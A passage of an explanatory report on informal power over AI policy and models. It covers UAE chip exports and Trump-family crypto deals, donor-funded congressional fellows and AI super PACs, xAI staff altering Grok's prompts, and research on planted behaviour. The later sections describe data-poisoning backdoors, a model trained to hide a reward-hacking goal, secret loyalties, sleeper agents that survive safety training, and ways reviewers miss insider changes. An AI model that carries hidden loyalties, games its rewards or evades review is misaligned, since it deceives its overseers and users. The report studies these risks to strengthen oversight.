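The department cited the UAE's help in the war with Iran. *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*, in The Jerusalem Post, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the war began. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE became the only country in its new export category that does not belong to any of the international export control groups. Israel and Saudi Arabia are not in the category.

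Licences for companies such as G42 had been contentious inside the US government. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new system prevented that debate. Sceptical officials used to be able to object to each application, but approved buyers can now order chips without applying each time. As with most export controls, the department did not have to consult the public before introducing the system.

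### The payments to World Liberty Financial

Trump, Steve Witkoff and their sons founded the cryptocurrency company World Liberty Financial in 2024. Witkoff later became Trump's Middle East envoy. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump took office, a company backed by Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million. The Wall Street Journal revealed the sale a year later, and a World Liberty spokesperson confirmed it to Weiss in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* (2026).

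The two men who signed for the buyer held senior posts at G42. *American National Security for Sale*, a report by Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee, adds that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, joined World Liberty's board. It also cites press reports that Trump family entities received at least $187 million up front and the Witkoffs at least $31 million.

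The second transaction involved MGX, which invested $2 billion in Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange, in 2025. MGX paid in USD1, a "stablecoin" issued by World Liberty, meaning a digital token that holders can redeem for a dollar. The $2 billion was not a gift to the Trumps, since it bought MGX a stake in Binance. World Liberty gained because the issuer of a stablecoin holds the dollars behind it and earns interest on them until someone redeems the tokens. At 4% a year,

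$2 billion × 0.04 = $80 million

and Bloomberg estimated that the Trump family would be entitled to about $30 million of that. The payment also raised the total value of USD1 from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion, so nearly all of the new coin's early growth came from one customer.

### Did the money buy chips?

The Senate Democrats list ten decisions that benefited the UAE after the World Liberty sale, and say these decisions raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the sale may also have violated the foreign emoluments clause, which bars federal officeholders from accepting payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Lawsuits in Trump's first term ended without a final ruling on what the clause covers.

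World Liberty's spokesperson called any connection between the sale and the chip decisions "100% false". The White House said that Trump's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it," and said his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told Congress that the UAE would have got the technology anyway, because the United States wants to export AI chips.

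The order of events does not show that anyone traded chips for money. Several of the ten decisions also affected countries other than the UAE. In May 2025, for instance, the Commerce Department withdrew Biden's limits on chip exports to many countries. In November 2025 it approved the same number of chips for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, as for G42, which supports Helberg's account. The UAE did better than Saudi Arabia in July 2026, but by then it had helped the United States in a war.

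The terms of the sale are more suspicious than its date. The price valued World Liberty at about $1 billion when its only product was a cryptocurrency token, and the buyer got no rights to that token, according to Ledger Insights. An investor might still have paid that much in the hope that the Trump name would attract customers. To establish an exchange, investigators would need evidence such as a message linking the two deals, or records showing that officials were about to refuse the chips until the payment arrived, and nobody has published either.

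Tahnoon could have influence without any bargain, because the president's family has a reason to keep a large business partner content. Their shared business interests have since grown. In August 2026, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Tahnoon and his co-investors also owned 49% of the holding company for World Liberty's planned bank. A federal regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier. IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that a Democratic lawmaker was still questioning the timing of the original sale in late November, and that the company and the White House still denied a conflict of interest.

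### What safeguards remain

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, mainly reviews deals that give a foreigner control of an American business, or certain rights in a sensitive one, such as a board seat or access to technical secrets. A small stake without those rights can fall outside its remit, so an investor like MGX has a reason not to ask for them. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it examined MGX's stakes in AI companies. In March 2025 it cleared G42's investment in Cerebras, an American AI chip maker.

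Microsoft provides a more unusual check on G42. It invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024 and took a board seat, after G42 removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. A binding agreement with both governments gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft knows far more about G42's systems than a visiting inspector could learn, but it earns money from G42, so it might hesitate to report a breach that would stop the business.

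The Senate Democrats cite reports that G42 supplied technology that China used to improve its missiles, and that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to another investment firm instead of giving them up. Helberg said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties with China.

In February 2026 Helberg told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system to show American officials whether anyone was using its chips in breach of export rules. Such a system could address the problem of remote customers, which cannot be solved by counting racks. But in April the State Department described G42 and its partners as still "exploring" the idea, according to Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Public accounts do not establish that the system is working.

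G42's April 2027 deadline gives Washington its clearest remaining leverage. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies so that G42 could keep buying chips after that date. G42 declined to comment. Majority owners could normally replace the board, including Tahnoon as chairman, but he would still be the UAE's national security adviser and the chairman of MGX, and the data centres would still be in Abu Dhabi.

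## Donors who pay for AI policy staff and election campaigns

Sheikh Tahnoon's companies get shares and data centres in return for their money. Other wealthy people try to influence American AI policy by giving money away. They pay the salaries of specialists who work for legislators and officials, or pay for election advertisements. Some donors want strict rules for AI companies, and others want hardly any.

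### How the Horizon fellowships work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, trains specialists in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies and helps them find jobs in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Horizon pays their salaries while they work as full-time advisers to the host office. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law on staff exchanges, allows this, according to Bordelon's (2023) Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

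The programme began at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving and funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It offered the first fellows placements of 6 or 12 months starting in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million to pay for them. The Horizon Institute for Public Service now offers placements of up to two years. Its advertisement for last year's applicants, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, promised a community of more than 85 other fellows and alumni.

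Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $11.8 million of it, or 39%. Another $17.7 million came through four organisations that manage donor-advised funds, whose donors recommend where their money should go. The filings name only the managers, so outsiders can't tell who provided more than half of the total, or whether some of it also came from Moskovitz and Tuna.

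Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs, a directory of grant-makers. This policy does not rule out personal donations from the founders of AI companies.

### The dispute over independence

In October 2023 Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the main allies of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for developers of advanced AI.

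Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called this a conflict of interest. He thought fellows should not draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their backers might gain. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected the focus on human extinction to distract Congress from bias and privacy, and thought licences would protect the companies already in the lead.

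Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He said that Horizon did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or steer them to particular offices, and that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy. He did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, even at the start.

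The reply on screening is only partly convincing. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", but also that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, an organisation known for one concern will attract applicants who share it.

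The suggestion that the donors wanted to make money is weaker. Moskovitz promised to put any return from Anthropic into philanthropy, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June. But a donor with no financial motive can still have too much say over what legislators hear.

### What the fellows changed

At least two of the fellows attended a Senate meeting on AI in September 2023 that was closed to the press and the public. The fellows were also well placed to influence which problems an office worked on, because overloaded senators tend to cede authority to better-informed staff. However, Heinrich's office said that his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's office said that its fellow had little to do with AI policy.

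Licensing is the obvious place to look for a decision that donor funding changed. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. He had other sources for the idea, as Sam Altman had urged Congress to license advanced AI. Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, had also shared a licensing proposal with about 40 congressional staff. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and said the money did not influence its recommendations.

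The proposal did not become law. A later Politico article, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*, described a rival campaign led by IBM and Meta. By then Representative Ted Lieu, who had once said he was "freaked out" by frontier models, wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent.

The Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow as permanent staff, although that fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a charity evaluator's recommendation, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. The donors may therefore have their largest effect on who works in government years later, when taxpayers are paying the salaries. Bordelon does not identify a vote or a clause that a fellow changed.

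### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Much of the campaign money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The largest AI network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that would override state AI laws. It reported to the FEC that it received $50.3 million between August and December 2025 and spent $11 million. By the end of March 2026 it had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, and four people had given about $75 million of that. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each.

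The network's own totals are much higher. It told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. It claimed more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). These figures include nonprofits as well as super PACs. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, lists one affiliated nonprofit whose finances are not public.

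Public First, a rival network that supports tighter rules, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money is spent on elections. The money can still help campaigns indirectly, because a group whose policy work is paid for can spend more of its other donations on them. Public First's allies included You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen that focuses mainly on AI regulation.

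Innovation Council Action, the anti-regulation group that Sacks endorsed, promised in March to spend $100 million on the midterms. According to Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, the money never appeared, and the group dissolved its super PAC without raising or spending anything. Two of the group's three directors are senior executives at Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, which says it is not involved and that staff may join nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. The group has since turned to lobbying and events. In August it sponsored an event where Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke, so it has some access to officials even without spending on campaigns.

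### The main races

AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to the writer Molly White's calculations from FEC filings in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. The table combines her race-by-race results in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) with figures from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

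| Race | For light regulation | For stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's affiliates: $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham, depending on the count | None reported | Graham lost |
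| Colorado 8th District | None reported | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans. You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in the primary | Rutinel beat Evans |
| Alabama 2nd District | None reported | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |

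Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. Leading the Future could say that it helped to defeat him, though his side spent nearly twice as much. Lasher, who won the seat, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry's donors did not keep an advocate of regulation out of it.

After that primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Easy wins in safe seats make a network's success rate misleading. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White writes that the cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network, which Leading the Future resembles, backed winners in 86 of 93 races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was already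 the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

### Whether the money changed policy

A donation to a candidate in a safe seat can do little to change the election, but it may help the donor get a meeting afterwards. White thinks such spending is meant to buy or reward loyalty. This is a reasonable reading, although the filings list payments and not what donors received in return.

The campaigns clearly affected what candidates talked about, though often not in the way Leading the Future wanted. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". In *The AI Election* (2026), Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against large technology companies, counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding the industry to account. One advertisement attacked Buckhout for accepting an AI super PAC's support.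 Public anger about data centres and jobs would have made AI an issue anyway, but the donors gave their opponents something easy to attack. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The election results do not link the money to any bill, vote or appointment. Most newly elected members will not take their seats until January 2027, so they have not had a chance to use their office to help donors. A sitting legislator may already have dropped a clause to avoid being targeted as Bores was, but an investigator would need drafts, messages or testimony to establish that.

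The Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter campaign finance laws, argues in *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) that AI donors' earlier gifts to Trump's administration brought "returns" in the form of influence over policy. The policy closest to Leading the Future's aims is Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. But Sacks had also pressed for that order, as had Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, so nobody can credit the campaign money with it.

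### Can anyone hold the donors to account?

The best defence of the fellowships is Zwetsloot's argument that government offices need their own experts so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He also said he hoped programmes like his would one day be unnecessary. A senator can ignore a fellow's advice or dismiss the fellow. But the senator chooses from people whom donors have paid to train, and researchers with other concerns may have no comparable programme. Raji told Bordelon that her side was less organised and had less money. Horizon and Open Philanthropy pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science, also pay for fellows. Congress could reduce its dependence on all of them by hiring more technical staff itself.

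Public disclosure of campaign spending has gaps, though voters can still reject the candidates donors back, as South Carolina's did. Building the Future, an affiliate of Leading the Future, spent $2.5 million on Graham and began running advertisements only in mid-October. Its reports up to the end of September showed no income, so voters could not learn from them who was paying. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's investigation, says that the network also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group says that this broke disclosure rules.

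A donor also loses much less from an election defeat than a candidate does. Graham lost the Senate race, while Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. In Bovens's terms, voters are a forum for the candidates but not for the people who pay for the advertisements. Voters can deny donors the result they paid for, and in 2026 they often did, but Andreessen, Brockman, Amodei and Moskovitz can give again at the next election without having to explain the last one to anybody.

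## Grok's altered instructions and the staff who can change a model

An engineer at an AI company can sometimes change what a chatbot tells millions of people by editing a few lines of text, whereas donors have to work through candidates, legislators or officials. The best-documented examples come from Musk's company xAI, whose chatbot Grok also answers questions on his social network, X. Three times in 2025, Grok misbehaved in public after someone changed its instructions or the code that delivered them, and xAI gave an explanation each time.

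### February, May and July 2025

In February 2025, days after xAI released Grok 3, an X user posted screenshots of the model's system prompt. The prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Trump spreading misinformation, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. Igor Babuschkin, the co-founder who led xAI's engineering, replied that an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that xAI reversed the change once users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, he also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and thought the instruction would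 help, and that code reviewers had missed the change.

At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again. Grok began telling X users about "white genocide" in South Africa when they had asked about baseball, video games or a streaming service. Musk has often made similar claims, which the South African government strongly denies. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, tested Grok by posting a photo from a dog show and asking whether it was true. Grok replied about white farmers. Because it kept making nearly identical points, she concluded that someone had hard-coded the response. In a statement late the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee who had got around its code review, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025). The company did not say what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's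 *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

xAI did not blame an individual for the July incident. Late on 7 July it updated some code that fed into Grok, and the update brought back old instructions that the company had meant to retire. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI's engineers then ran experiments to find which lines had caused this, according to the company's apology, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. xAI had separately published an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. It removed that one on 8 July, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling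 itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reported.

The changes in Grok's behaviour are well documented because thousands of people could read its answers, but the evidence about who changed it, and why, comes almost entirely from xAI. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* noted that people were sceptical about how many rogue employees the company seemed to have. Musk is an obvious suspect because the February change protected his reputation and the May change repeated his opinions, but nobody has produced a message in which he ordered either. The employees may have done what they thought he would like. If so, Musk influenced Grok without giving any order for an investigator to find.

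A model can also defer to its owner without any employee telling it to. According to a post by the programmer Willison (2025), xAI explained in July 2025 that Grok 4, when asked for its opinion, reasoned that it had none and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company then added an instruction to base responses on independent analysis. An auditor who finds that a model favours its owner therefore can't assume that someone planted the bias.

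### What became of xAI's promises

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised checks to stop employees from changing a prompt without review, and a "24/7 monitoring team", SpaceDaily reported.

xAI did start publishing the prompts, and was still doing so in November 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025). But by June 2026 it had not updated the collection since December, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. In April Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts for its chat products. Future of Life Institute still gave xAI credit for publishing, but both assessments suggest that the collection had gone stale. The company might not have changed a prompt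 in those months, though that seems unlikely after the number of changes it made in 2025.

The prompts xAI published were still incomplete in July 2025. Willison found in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that they had never included the line about political correctness that xAI blamed for the incident. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and he recommended that it publish each new version automatically. Otherwise, the public may review a different prompt from the one the model receives.

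The promise about reviews is harder to check. The July incident happened less than eight weeks after the May one, but a code update that restored old instructions caused it. A review rule that covered only direct edits to the prompt might not have caught that update. That month the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from members of Congress, asked the company which checks it had introduced.

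xAI's own timeline gives some indication of how well the monitoring worked. The faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. The company says it noticed the bad responses that morning and began investigating immediately. Even if the monitoring team raised the alarm, xAI left Grok running for several more hours.

There is no widely reported case from 2026 of an xAI employee secretly changing Grok's instructions. In August 2026 Grok made false accusations against Musk and attributed them to a "prompt-injection glitch", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). In prompt injection, a model treats text from an outsider as an instruction, so an employee need not have been involved. But a chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, because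 it may be a guess. The lack of known cases is also less reassuring because xAI did not keep its published prompts up to date.

### Where staff can alter a model

Staff can also change other parts of an AI system, though the system prompt is the easiest. Companies rarely publish how many people must approve a change, so the middle column of the table describes ordinary engineering practice except where it names a company.

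| What staff can change | Who normally has to agree | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The person editing it and one code reviewer | The full text if the company publishes it. Otherwise leaks and strange answers |
| Written behaviour rules | Several authors and senior managers | The full text at Anthropic and OpenAI, but not at xAI or Google DeepMind |
| Training data and rewards | A researcher and a reviewer or team leader | Almost nothing |
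| Model weights | At Anthropic, two people to authorise access | Nothing, unless a stolen copy turns up |
| Access settings | Product or security staff, though executives can often make exceptions | Customers can see their own limits but not other people's |

A change to the system prompt takes effect at once, and the company can reverse it just as fast, but its effects are imprecise. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". Golbeck thought that whoever changed Grok in May had made a mistake that caused the response to appear far more often than intended. Outsiders mostly catch clumsy changes. An instruction that affected only questions about one merger or one election might have lasted much longer, so the known incidents may make detection look faster than it is.

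Changes to a model's training are slower and harder to trace than changes to its instructions. Developers train a model on examples, then use scores, called rewards, to encourage some answers over others. At xAI, a team that includes hundreds of experts helps train Grok on subjects from finance to science. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported that the company replaced the team's head in June 2026. He was a "college-aged engineer" who had been at xAI for a year and a half, and his replacement was an engineer from Musk's satellite business. Nobody has accused either man of slanting Grok, but whoever holds that job can influence which answers hundreds of people treat as good, without touching any code.

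When Anthropic tightened the security of its model weights in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to them. Its safety policy at the time said the security standard was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, such as staff with lasting access to the systems that process the weights. If an employee took a copy of the weights, state law might not require the developer to report it. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but both laws count unauthorised access to the weights as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury, according to the Future of Life Institute.

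Senior people can often override the normal process for changing access settings. Experts who graded OpenAI for the Future of Life Institute recommended removing the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. xAI says its framework for handling serious risks complies with California's law (xAI, 2025), but the same experts found no procedure connecting a breach of its risk thresholds to decisions about deployment. Companies can also authorise limits on a model without telling users. In June 2026, Fortune's Sharon Goldman reported that critics had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage" because Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. A user who gets a worse answer than expected can't easily tell whether the cause is company policy or one employee's meddling.

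### Who writes the rules for Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trains Claude using written rules that it calls a constitution. According to the acknowledgements in the January 2026 version, the main author is Amanda Askell, who leads the company's work on Claude's character. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of it, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature and psychology. Jared Kaplan helped set the document's direction, and Holden Karnofsky gave feedback throughout. Olah and Kaplan are also among the founders who control most of Anthropic's shareholder votes.

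OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, a rulebook of about 28,000 words. People who rate the model's answers use it as a guide, and OpenAI trains some models to reason about its text before they reply. In August 2025 the company published the results of a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI changed some of the text in response, but it decided which suggestions to adopt.

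Neither the constitution nor the Model Spec specifies who must approve a revision. Formal authority presumably rests with each company's management and, above it, the board. But a director is unlikely to argue over one sentence in such a long document, so the people who draft it probably have a lot of real authority, as Aghion and Tirole's model would predict.

Publishing a model's rules provides some protection. The Future of Life Institute lists six dated versions of the Model Spec between May 2024 and December 2025, which anyone can compare. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude can refuse to help someone seize power illegitimately, even if the instruction comes from Anthropic. The company could rewrite that rule, but it would have to publish the change or train Claude on a different text from the one it publishes. xAI and Google DeepMind have published no detailed rules of this kind,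 so outsiders have nothing to compare their models' behaviour with. Meta has promised to publish some.

Outsiders can also sometimes recover training documents from the model itself. A user used Claude Opus 4.5 to recover a document of about 14,000 tokens (word fragments) on Claude's character, and Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training. But outsiders cannot rely on this method, especially if someone has trained the model to hide what it learned.

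### Experiments with hidden changes

Researchers have planted hidden behaviour in models in order to find out how much effort it takes and whether anyone can detect it.

In October 2025 a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many harmful documents someone would have to slip into a model's training data to change how it behaves (Souly, Rando, Chapman and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish whenever it saw a particular phrase. One hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 did at every model size tested.

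Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to corrupt. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion, so the planted share was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

For the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the share was about 0.0035%, more than 20 times the other model's. Both models learned the behaviour.

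Spot checks are unlikely to find so few documents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer reads 10,000 documents picked at random from 100 million. The chance of seeing even one of the 250 is

1 − (1 − 250 ÷ 100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 2.5%

Software that scans every document would do better, provided that it knew what to look for.

The researchers had in mind outside attackers, who might post documents online and hope a developer collects them. An employee who works on the training data could add them directly. But producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, and the researchers said it was unclear whether their result would hold for larger models or more complex behaviour. Loyalty to a person is much more complex, because the model would have to identify that person's interests in many situations and act on them without making this obvious.

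An earlier experiment, on detecting hidden goals, appeared in March 2025 in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues. They trained a model to pursue the concealed goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers. The model learned about 52 invented quirks in that system, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. Its training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them, but it also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had picked up a general aim and not just a set of habits.

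Four teams who did not know the goal then investigated the model. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only question the model, as a customer would, and failed. The result is encouraging for auditors inside a company, but less so for outside testers, who often get only the kind of access the fourth team had. The successful teams relied heavily on searching the training data, and an insider who planted a loyalty might be able to remove or disguise the evidence there.

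Sheshadri and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, studied secret loyalties more directly by building 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties. Asking a model directly did not reveal its behaviour. An AI investigator tried to discover it with various tools. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help the investigator, and the most useful ones used other models to write many different questions. Success also depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained into the model, so a good score against one set of planted behaviours may not carry over to another.

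Ordinary safety training doesn't necessarily remove hidden behaviour either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived safety training. When the researchers trained the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behaviour, some learned to hide it better.

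None of these experiments establishes that a commercial model has a secret loyalty, or that one employee could give it one. The researchers had permission to alter their models and did not have to get past colleagues, access controls or pre-release tests. Most of the models were also much smaller or simpler than commercial ones. Different teams train a frontier model in many stages, and a later stage could weaken an earlier change. Even so, the experiments make it unwise to treat a model's denial, or a clean result from a few standard tests, as proof that it has no secret loyalty.

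### How much one insider can do

An employee acting alone today seems unlikely to succeed in building a secret loyalty into a leading model. Hundreds of people work on such a model, engineers review one another's code, and company systems log who changed what. xAI evidently traced the February change to one person quickly. A secret loyalty would also have to survive later training and testing and escape the notice of colleagues, any of whom could go to a manager, a regulator or a newspaper.

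The Grok incidents support only part of that argument. They suggest that a company can reverse a visible change and find the person responsible. But reviewers missed the change in February, and an employee bypassed them in May. Users of X were able to report the February change because Babuschkin's team had left the prompts open for anyone to read, but nobody outside a company can read its training data in the same way.

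Code review works best between equals, because a reviewer who rejects a co-founder's change takes a bigger risk than one who rejects a new recruit's. A lawsuit by Devin Kim, an early member of the xAI team that refines Grok after its initial training, illustrates the risk. Kim alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

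The complaint blames Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rather than Musk. *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (Bellan, 2026) reports the allegation that Ba ignored Musk's instructions on safety and misrepresented a model to avoid tests required in Europe, until Musk intervened. xAI did not immediately respond to Bellan, and no court has ruled on the claims. If they are true, a senior engineer could defy even the owner for a while because the owner did not know about it, and Kim, who did know, lost his job.

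Whistleblower protection varies a lot between companies. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic's policy 10 out of 10 for provisions specific to AI safety, OpenAI's 6 and xAI's 0. Those scores rate the policies themselves, and a company can still punish people who use them. All nine companies assessed scored 0 for outside certification of their whistleblowing systems.

### When AI does the engineering

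Human colleagues are a check partly because there are many of them and they don't all think alike. As AI systems take over writing, reviewing and testing code, that check could weaken even if the written procedure stays the same.

Suppose a harmful change has to get past five reviewers, each with a 50% chance of spotting it. If they judge independently, the chance that all five miss it is

0.5^5 ≈ 3%

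If the company replaces them with five copies of one AI model that share a blind spot, the chance could be close to 50%. If that model is secretly loyal to the person making the change, the review is worthless. Using models from different developers would be safer, though a company may not want to show its code to a rival's AI.

Forethought describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. In its scenario, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system that follows any lawful instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits too, but managers argue that these would slow the work. The system would then follow unethical but legal instructions, including one to insert a secret loyalty into the next model.

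Automation could also make it harder for an insider to tamper with a model. An AI reviewer can read every change and every training document, which no human team could do, and it doesn't get tired. It also has no career to protect if a co-founder asks it to approve an improper change. Developers could train it to refuse to help build hidden loyalties into a model and to report anyone who asks. How well this works depends on who writes the reviewer's instructions and who receives its reports. An executive who controls both could still tamper with the model, even if the reviewer stops junior staff from doing so.

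Forethought therefore recommends that security measures against secret loyalties should work even against senior executives, and that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards while seizing power. Safeguards that the leader cannot remove alone, such as government oversight or technically enforced terms of use, would be harder to get around, but they would have to be in place before the engineers who might object have left.

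## Elon Musk at DOGE and the laws that reach informal power

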